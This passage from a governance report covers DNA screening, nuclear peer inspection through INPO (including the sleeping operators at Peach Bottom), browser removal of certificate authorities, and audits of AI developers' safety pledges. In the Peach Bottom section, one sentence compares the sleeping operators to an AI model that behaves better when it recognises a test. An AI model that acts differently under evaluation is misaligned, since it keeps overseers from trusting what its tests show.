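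For biological weapons, another way to deal with outsiders is to guard something an attacker needs whichever model they use. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed the June letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support cost them little, since other companies would pay for the screening. But they were right that screening would help, because a DNA supplier can stop a dangerous order even if the customer planned it with a model whose developer has signed nothing. Cyberattacks are harder to stop this way, because an attacker with a downloaded model may not need to buy anything else.

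## Inspecting competitors: the nuclear operators' institute after Three Mile Island

DNA makers are asking Congress for audits, but American nuclear utilities arranged their own in 1979 and have sent engineers to inspect one another's plants ever since. This is the most thorough self-regulation in any of the older fields, but its best-known success came only after a federal regulator had closed the plant involved.

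### Why the utilities agreed to inspections

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, and later studies found no clear harm to people nearby. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake but noticed it in time, and nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

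A presidential commission concluded that utilities needed to do more than meet the requirements of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

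Utilities had good reason to worry about each other's plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, point out that the United States had other ways to generate electricity, so another accident could have closed every reactor. INPO's founders first considered putting outsiders on its board, but they decided that utilities would not respect such a board and filled it with utility executives instead.

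### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO regularly sends a team to inspect each plant, on average about every 17 months in 1991. Each team includes INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities. The teams watch operators and maintenance crews at work, check equipment and procedures, and assess managers. INPO sets objectives but lets each plant decide how to meet them. Unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care certifiers, INPO's teams also check whether people follow the procedures.

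At the end of a visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in front of the other managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year it gathers the chief executives and shows them everyone's grades. One executive called this meeting "management by embarrassment", in a passage that Taylor and Wolak quote from Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. The executive said that those with the best grades get praise and a plaque, while those with the worst have to sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

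INPO originally sent its full reports to every utility, but its inspectors softened their language to avoid exposing a member. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner. Chief executives can still compare grades, but the details stay private enough for inspectors to be blunt.

INPO also collects reports of mistakes and equipment failures, and warns plants about those that could happen elsewhere. In February 1990, for example, it warned them about badly adjusted relief valves. In 1985 it set up an academy to accredit utilities' training programmes. An NRC history records that it accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites within five months. INPO's president, Zack Pate, promised to name utilities that missed its deadlines, so that they would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

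James Ellis, who later led INPO, lists its exclusive focus on safety as one of five reasons for its success. Responsible Care, by contrast, belonged to a trade association that also had to defend its members' reputation.

### An insurer that uses the grades

Embarrassment works only on executives who care what their peers think, but bad grades can also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) insures owners against damage to their own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and that INPO's inspections influence the premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance for accident cleanup, so a utility would find it hard to leave INPO even though membership is voluntary.

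NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers. When one member has an accident, the others help pay for it, and they also suffer from the damage to the industry's reputation. Every member therefore has a financial reason to want careless plants inspected.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and for several years its leaders ignored INPO's complaints. Pate set out the whole dispute in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

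In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and told the chief executive, James Everett. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to Everett that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to complain about an incident in which operators had mishandled control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The NRC fined the company $200,000 over the rods, according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* compiled by TMI-Alert, a campaign group. That November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately. By then INPO's inspectors had seen some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

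INPO's inspectors had missed the worst problem. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on duty. They told managers, who took no effective action, and then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that control room staff had slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, mainly on the night shift, so the problem had begun by about the time of INPO's last visit. Operators have good reason to stay awake when they know inspectors are in the building, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. The NRC had also failed to catch the problem, although one of its inspectors had seen an operator dozing in 1985.

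After the shutdown, Everett asked INPO to form a panel of five industry advisers. The company's recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. In August, Pate told a board committee that the company's approach to running its reactors had not changed and probably would not. In September, the executives told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant. An NRC spokesman called the NRC chairman's response "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give" (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO again rated the plant 5. When its team presented more findings in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

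In December the company refused to show INPO its own investigation of the sleeping operators. Pate insisted, and an INPO manager eventually read seven inches of interview notes that nobody had summarised. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

In his letter of 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have suffered consequences. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC. Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later. Everett retired in April.

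The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. In 1989 it allowed the plant to restart, after the company had retrained its operators and put less comfortable chairs in the control room. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million. The proposed fine was about 0.5 per cent of that amount.

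### What INPO could not do alone

Later accounts tend to give INPO too much credit. Taylor and Wolak describe a stalemate that INPO resolved by forming the industry panel, but they leave out the shutdown order, which Pate's letter shows came before the panel. Trout writes that INPO got the executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter suggests a more open method, since Pate asked the company itself to hand over the information.

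INPO warned Philadelphia Electric for 27 months before the NRC shut down the company's plant, and the company's leaders kept their jobs throughout. In the free-rider calculation, INPO was likely to detect bad management, but the executives lost little by ignoring the warnings until the shutdown forced the company to spend about $5 million a month on replacement electricity.

The NRC had also fined and criticized the company without much success. The NRC could close a plant, but the board decided who ran the company. Pate's letter gave the directors an expert judgement that senior management was the problem. Because the letter came from the utility industry's own institute, the executives could not easily dismiss it as the opinion of officials who had never run a plant.

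Peer pressure has sometimes worked without a federal order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. But those companies knew the NRC could act if they refused. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar institute for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman wanted the institute in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

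### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors have become more reliable. A plant's capacity factor is its output over a year as a percentage of what it would produce at full power all year. Taylor and Wolak report that the national average rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. They also cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which estimated that a running reactor's chance of an unplanned shutdown had been falling as each plant gained experience, and that it fell faster after Three Mile Island. INPO's own performance index, which includes emergency shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

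Unplanned shutdowns are a reasonable proxy for accident risk, because something has usually gone wrong and the operators have to respond correctly. The accident at Three Mile Island began with one. But shutdowns are also expensive. In Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, an INPO executive puts the cost of even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Utilities therefore had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, just as chemical companies had a commercial reason to prevent accidents.

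INPO was also only one of several changes that could have improved reliability. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Change | When | Why it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter NRC oversight | After 1979 | Utilities had to correct weaknesses found after the accident |
| Payment by results | At California's Diablo Canyon from 1988, and later elsewhere | Owners earned more if their reactors ran for longer |
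| Mergers and management contracts | 45 operators in 1995 fell to 25 by 2012 | Experienced companies took over plants from owners with only one |
| Wholesale electricity markets | From the 1990s | Reactors were cheap to run and could sell at prices set by more expensive plants |

The timing suggests that these other changes mattered a good deal. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average capacity factor was about 56% in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Most of the gain came more than ten years after the utilities founded INPO, though its training and inspections may have taken time to work.

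In the 1996 study, the plants with the highest risk before Three Mile Island improved most, as one would expect if INPO put most pressure on the worst performers. But some of those plants had probably just been unlucky and would have improved anyway. Since every utility joined INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare with its members. INPO probably made the plants safer, but nobody can say by how much, and the clean record since 1979 is too short to settle the question.

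### Davis-Besse

Safety and reliability usually go together in a nuclear plant, but they conflict when an owner has to stop a working reactor to look for damage. In 2001 the NRC feared that tubes in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse had cracked. It wanted the owner to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but then let the owner wait until February.

On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, according to NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Only a thin steel lining still held in the high-pressure water at that spot. In 2004 GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

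*Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports a task force's conclusion that the NRC, Davis-Besse's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up what other plants had learned. Acid had caused similar corrosion in two cases in 1987. INPO had built its warning system to stop utilities from overlooking this kind of evidence. Because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had criticised the plant. The NRC had certainly misjudged it. *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum 2016) notes that the NRC was still rating Davis-Besse among the country's best plants in April 2002.

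Electricity markets can make it even more tempting to postpone a shutdown. Taylor and Wolak put a reactor's running costs at about $15 per megawatt-hour and typical wholesale prices at $50 to $60, but Texas prices reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. A 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs when the price is $55, and almost $3 million when it is $3,000.

### Secrecy and the world association

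INPO's secrecy may make managers more candid, but it leaves the public with less information. GAO found that over two years the NRC had decided not to publish about 12 safety notices because INPO had already warned the plants privately. That was a small number compared with the roughly 90 notices the agency was issuing each year, but GAO still recommended that it publish its notices even when INPO had covered the same problem. In a letter to the NRC, Walsh, co-chair of the campaign group Retire Nine Mile One, complained that an industry group had become the watchdog and removed the scrutiny the law guaranteed.

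When one company's accident hurts the whole industry, companies can be encouraged to hide mistakes as well as to prevent them. After the 1979 accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear utilities, which wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

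In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It also sends teams of peers to inspect plants, but many of its members have no equivalent of NEIL or the NRC. *Good is not good enough*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that serious incidents continued and that WANO's managing director, Sig Berg, asked a conference, "Have we prevented events?"

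In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The main failure was too little protection against such a wave. Reviews by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) had concentrated on how well people ran their plants, so they could miss design weaknesses such as a low sea wall. WANO later widened its reviews to include emergency preparations and some aspects of design.

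### The start-ups of 2026

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but many of the companies now developing new reactors do not. Nine of them were in a US Energy Department pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors running by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year, and three others said they might. The remaining four did not reply or did not say.

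That count understates INPO's reach. Its supplier programme had 11 members, including several established manufacturers, and it had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies. Many of the start-ups had no reactor to inspect yet. INPO had also developed its methods for large conventional plants, so companies with small new designs could reasonably ask how those methods would apply to them. Still, Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits. The utilities that founded INPO, by contrast, did so just after an accident had threatened their whole industry.

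The NRC was meanwhile planning to cut its inspections of power plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But utilities obey INPO partly because the NRC can close their plants, so weaker federal oversight could eventually weaken INPO too. The pilot reactors are even further from the old system, because they can operate with the Energy Department's approval instead of an NRC licence.

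Insurance may lead some of the start-ups to join INPO, because insurers consult its recommended practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

### What AI developers could copy

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. They think voluntary groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, can make good use of the companies' expertise and resources. They address five recommendations to such groups and two to national regulators, so they do not expect the companies to manage alone.

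Trout proposes an AI equivalent of NEIL. A law would require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual they owned together. A developer could not use an insurer that it owned alone, because it would still bear its own risk. The mutual would have a reason to inspect its members, and each member would vote for its board. Trout argues that this would address free riding and the unilateralist's curse, since other developers would gain some influence over a company that was too confident in its own model. The law could also protect cooperation on safety from antitrust claims.

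Trout argues that the history of nuclear insurance supports paying in advance. Since 1975, American reactor owners have had to share the cost of a very large accident, but they pay only after it happens. They set up INPO and an effective mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. The accident could explain the change just as well, because it showed every owner what a failure at another owner's reactor could cost.

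An AI mutual would also have no past catastrophes to calculate premiums from. Trout replies that an insurer facing enormous losses cannot wait for data and has to study the risk beforehand, but estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion. Developers would therefore still not pay for the worst disasters. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance but did not fund the paper.

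AI companies would find inspections by competitors harder to copy. Utilities seldom competed for customers, so they risked little by letting in an engineer from another company. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI might learn about its next model. The companies could send independent specialists instead, but would lose some of the pressure of facing one's peers. They would also need more frequent inspections, because a developer can release several new models in the 17 months between INPO's visits.

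It would be easier to copy the way Pate circulated a bad report. Under the White House accord, auditors' findings will go to a committee of the company's own board. Philadelphia Electric's executives received INPO's findings for years, and a board committee heard them in August 1987. But the executives left only after Pate's letter had gone to the full board and the NRC. AI companies could agree in advance that auditors will send serious findings to an insurer, major investors and a public authority. That authority would need the power to stop dangerous work, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

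## Punishing breaches without a law: browsers and web certificate authorities

Browser makers such as Google, Apple and Mozilla can themselves end another company's business in website certificates by changing the list of certificate issuers their software trusts. They have done so several times since 2011. The nuclear industry's inspectors had less power: they could embarrass a badly run utility, but only a federal agency could close its plant.

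### How a browser decides which websites are genuine

When you visit your bank's website, your browser has to check that it has connected to the bank's computer. The site presents a certificate, a small file that links its domain name to an encryption key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that whoever requested it controls the domain. Chrome may show a warning if it does not recognise the authority, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The list of authorities that a browser accepts is called its root store.

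Normally any authority in the root store can issue a certificate for any website, so a bank cannot protect itself by choosing a careful authority. If a root store had 50 authorities, each with a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, there would be about a 40% chance each year of at least one break-in that put every website at risk. The authorities' customers also give them little reason to be careful, because website owners want certificates quickly and cheaply, while much of the harm from a false certificate falls on their visitors.

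Authorities and browser makers have met since 2005 in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that sets minimum rules for certificates. A new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers. But each browser maker controls its own root store, the list of authorities it accepts, and can impose stricter rules than the forum's.

### DigiNotar: dropped within days

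In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered the network on 17 June and made the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff noticed on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that had stopped working. They cancelled the false certificates they found but did not immediately tell customers or the government. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, complained about this in *Operation Black Tulip*.

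They had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. An attacker used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and may have read people's email and stolen their passwords. The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome had detected the false certificate because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites, so a similar attack on another company's site might have lasted much longer.

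The investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's records. Nobody could reliably tell good certificates from bad, so browser makers had to reject them all. Most had done so by early September, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's report. The Dutch state had also withdrawn its trust and taken over the company's operations, so the browser makers were not solely responsible for DigiNotar's collapse.

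### Logs that anyone can search

DigiNotar kept quiet about the break-in for 40 days, and browser makers cannot punish a breach they have not heard about. Google engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, which return signed and dated receipts. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates that lack these receipts. The logs are designed so that attempts to delete or alter old entries can be detected. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name and report any it did not request.

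In 2015, Google used the logs to catch Symantec, one of the largest authorities, issuing a false certificate for google.com. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) reported in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found several more with the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 such certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

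A log shows that a certificate exists, but not how carefully the authority checked the applicant. In January 2017 a posting on a Mozilla mailing list reported more suspect Symantec certificates. Google began by investigating 127, but after repeated questions to Symantec the number grew to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without supervising them properly. A contributor to *Google distrusts Symantec for mis-issuing 30,000 HTTPS certs*, a mailing list discussion, inferred that the logs could be used to identify the first 127 but not most of the rest.

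### Symantec: too large to drop at once

In early 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates. If Google had rejected them overnight, people would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore warnings altogether. Google also noted that when only one browser rejects an authority, users tend to blame the browser. Browser makers therefore have a free-rider problem of their own, because removing a bad authority benefits every browser's users, but the first browser maker to act gets the complaints.

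In March 2017 Google proposed to phase out Symantec's existing certificates and limit new ones to nine months. Website owners objected that they would suffer for Symantec's mistakes. Google had softened the plan by May, according to *Google Plan for Symantec posted* (Markham, 2017), a message to Mozilla's mailing list. Independent authorities would issue certificates on Symantec's behalf, and Chrome would keep accepting Symantec certificates issued since June 2016, because compulsory logging gave outsiders a reasonable chance of spotting false ones.

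Symantec decided instead to sell the business to a rival, DigiCert, for about $950 million and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares (Symantec, 2017). It had bought the business for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*, so it recovered its money if those shares were worth at least $330 million. Google scheduled the final removal for October 2018, 21 months after the investigation began (*Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates*, 2017). Symantec fared much better than DigiNotar partly because of its size, and partly because DigiNotar's certificates were already being used in an attack, while Google reported no attack that used Symantec's.

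### Entrust and the removals since

Google has since found a gentler way to remove an authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from later that year but accept older ones until they expired. In September Google set the start date at 12 November. Chrome uses the date on the log's receipt, so an authority cannot evade the deadline by backdating certificates, as some had done before.

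Google based this decision on six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, not on a single disaster. Some failures look trivial. In one report, Entrust counted 6,008 certificates as wrongly issued because of a typo in a policy document, although they met the forum's technical rules. But an authority that handles small errors badly may also handle a break-in badly, and small errors happen often enough to track. Ben Wilson of Mozilla gave Entrust until 7 June to submit a credible plan for regaining trust. Mozilla and Apple also decided to stop accepting Entrust's new certificates, and in January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

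Even this gentler method caused some accidental damage. SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* reports that two software projects, curl and Certifi, misinterpreted Mozilla's cut-off date.

In May 2025 Google announced that it would remove two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome would reject certificates they issued after 31 July. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) referred to "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year but did not describe them. A commentator in Security Magazine contrasted this with Mozilla's detailed explanation for dropping Entrust. Mozilla also removed some certificates in April 2026, but Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (2026) described this as routine maintenance.

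### The vote for 47-day certificates

Browser makers have long wanted certificates to expire sooner, because the information in them goes out of date, for example when somebody sells a domain, and the systems for cancelling certificates early are unreliable. Shorter lifetimes would also mean more frequent renewals, and the certificate authorities resisted the change for years. The voting results in the table come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The table counts a few other software suppliers with the browser makers and leaves out abstentions.

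| Year | Proposed maximum | Authorities, for and against | Browser makers, for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 398 days | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| 2025 | 47 days, from 2029 | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

Apple settled the matter between the second and third votes. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) reports that in February 2020 Apple told the forum that from September it would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Few website owners could do without visitors who use iPhones, so the authorities had to accept the limit they had voted down a year earlier. Apple didn't fully explain the consequences, and Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, had to ask it to publish that it would treat longer certificates as a breach of its policy.

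Apple also proposed the 2025 rule. At least six authorities that had opposed the 398-day limit in 2019 voted for the 47-day limit. Automatic renewal had made short lifetimes easier to manage, which may have changed some minds, but the authorities knew that Apple could impose a limit without them. They still had some influence over the details. The forum debated the proposal for two months, and the limit falls in stages, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029.

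Shorter certificate lifetimes will also make it easier for browsers to punish authorities. If a browser rejects only an authority's new certificates, the old ones can remain in use for up to 398 days. From 2029, new certificates will expire within seven weeks.

### Why the browser makers can enforce their rules

The browser makers' power depends on a few conditions. There are only a handful of major browsers, and an authority that even one of them stops trusting loses most of its value to customers. Outsiders can detect many breaches easily. Website owners can replace a bad authority's certificate with an equally good one from another authority, so the punishment need not deprive anyone of an essential service. Browser makers also don't depend on authorities for their income.

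These conditions explain why authorities take the threat of removal seriously, but there is less evidence that the removals made the web safer. DigiNotar's false certificates harmed people, and removing the company stopped the attack. In the later cases, Google acted on the risk of future harm, and nobody can observe how many attacks those removals prevented.

Ideally, the enforcer should not compete with the companies it polices, but Google runs both Chrome and a certificate authority. It was setting up that authority in 2017, and users in a forum thread, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (sahsanu), wondered whether this explained its treatment of Symantec. A commenter on Google's proposal noticed that many of Google's certificates depended on a root that Symantec owned, so Google was also a customer of the company it proposed to punish.

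But the evidence against Symantec was strong, and much of it was public. Mozilla investigated separately and disagreed with parts of Google's plan. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the final result as a consensus among browser makers. Mozilla and Apple also reached the same conclusion as Google about Entrust. A conflict of interest seems tolerable when the evidence is public and other enforcers judge it independently. The 2025 removals are harder to defend on these grounds because Google's announcement gave outsiders so little to check.

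### Who could act as a gatekeeper for AI?

No company controls access to AI as completely as browser makers control access to the web. The main candidates for a similar role are chip makers, cloud providers, insurers and large customers.

Developers would find chip makers the hardest to replace. Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips used for AI, and a developer that lost its supply would struggle to train its next leading model. But the developer's existing chips would keep working, so cutting off supply would do little about a dangerous model already in use. Chip makers also cannot easily see what customers do with their chips. Nvidia has a financial conflict of interest too, because it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

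Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, could act much faster. They could copy Google's method with Entrust by refusing to host a developer's new model while keeping its old ones online. The developer's customers would lose nothing they already relied on, which would make the threat more believable. But a provider that dropped a large developer would lose the revenue to a competitor, a much larger loss than a browser maker faces. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, which had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. Developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, could ignore the cloud providers.

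Insurers are more independent. They don't sell AI models, and they lose money when a client causes an accident. The nuclear operators' insurer shows that insurers can make safety inspections a condition of cover. But an insurer cannot switch off a model, and a developer can do without insurance unless a law, a lender or a major customer requires it. Insurers might also refuse to cover a risk they don't understand, which would leave nobody checking it.

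Banks, hospitals and government departments can often switch from one developer's model to another's, so the offender is replaceable, as the condition requires. Most of them also have no stake in the developers. Drug companies have already shown with synthetic DNA that large buyers can raise an industry's standards. However, no single customer has as much power as a browser maker, and customers have little reason to insist on safeguards that protect only other people.

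Having independent auditors decide whether a developer had committed a serious breach would reduce the cloud providers' conflict of interest. The auditors could publish their findings, and each provider's contracts could require it to refuse the developer's next model until the auditors were satisfied. The providers would need to adopt such terms separately, because a joint refusal to deal with a customer could break antitrust law. A provider could still ignore a finding against a company it partly owned, but outsiders would know because the finding would be public.

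AI also lacks an equivalent of the certificate logs. Cloud providers could create one by refusing to run a new model until its developer had put a dated test report in a public register. Outsiders could then see which models had no report and whether the tests came before the release. Like the certificate logs, the register would not show how well the checks were done. It would also miss harm during training unless developers had to file a report before training began.

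## Checking what AI developers have done with their own commitments, 2023–2026

Without such a register, anyone who wants to know whether AI developers keep their safety promises has to rely mainly on what the developers publish about themselves. Researchers who checked the 2023 promises this way found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had said they would do. Some promises have since changed, and Google and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason.

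### What the companies have promised

| Date | Commitment | Who made it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House pledges | Seven companies, later 16 | Eight promises on testing, security and openness |
| From September 2023 | Safety frameworks | Anthropic, later at least 11 others | Safeguards matched to a model's abilities |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | Publish a framework, and hold back any model whose risks the company cannot control |
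| September 2026 | White House accord | Six companies | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges to President Biden's White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share what they learned about risks, and protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made sound and pictures, publish reports, research harm to society, and work on problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The original text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to the products the first signatories were already selling.

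In the same month as the first pledges, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists the Forum's aims, including safety research, best practices, and sharing information with lawmakers and academics. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI. Many of them had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies there also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Wildeford, in *The promises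 and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around that date. A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

The September 2026 accord came largely from one of the companies it covers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly suggested it at a state dinner and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign, which matters because both run large cloud services and so could put pressure on other developers. Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* notes that each signatory may choose its own evaluator and decide whether to publish the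 findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no single method of testing.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Nobody set a date for the auditors to finish, so the committees may well meet before the audits are finished.

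Outsiders know even less about another voluntary scheme, and they can't check whether companies follow it because they haven't seen its terms. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates three months later, asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process for reviewing models.

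### Scoring the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, using the wording of the pledges, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what the item required. Leaks and news reports did not count.

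Two of them scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the other 117. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on questions like these, so the pledges left a lot of room for interpretation, and small differences between companies' scores mean little.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's existing business better.

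Signing early may have mattered less than being a large AI developer. Inflection, a much smaller company, was one of the first seven to sign and scored 37%, below the later group's average. The other six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74%. Large companies also have more staff to write public documents, which helps their scores under this method whether or not their models are safer.

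The individual items show a wider range than the averages do.

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It tests for all the risks named in the pledges | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
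| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

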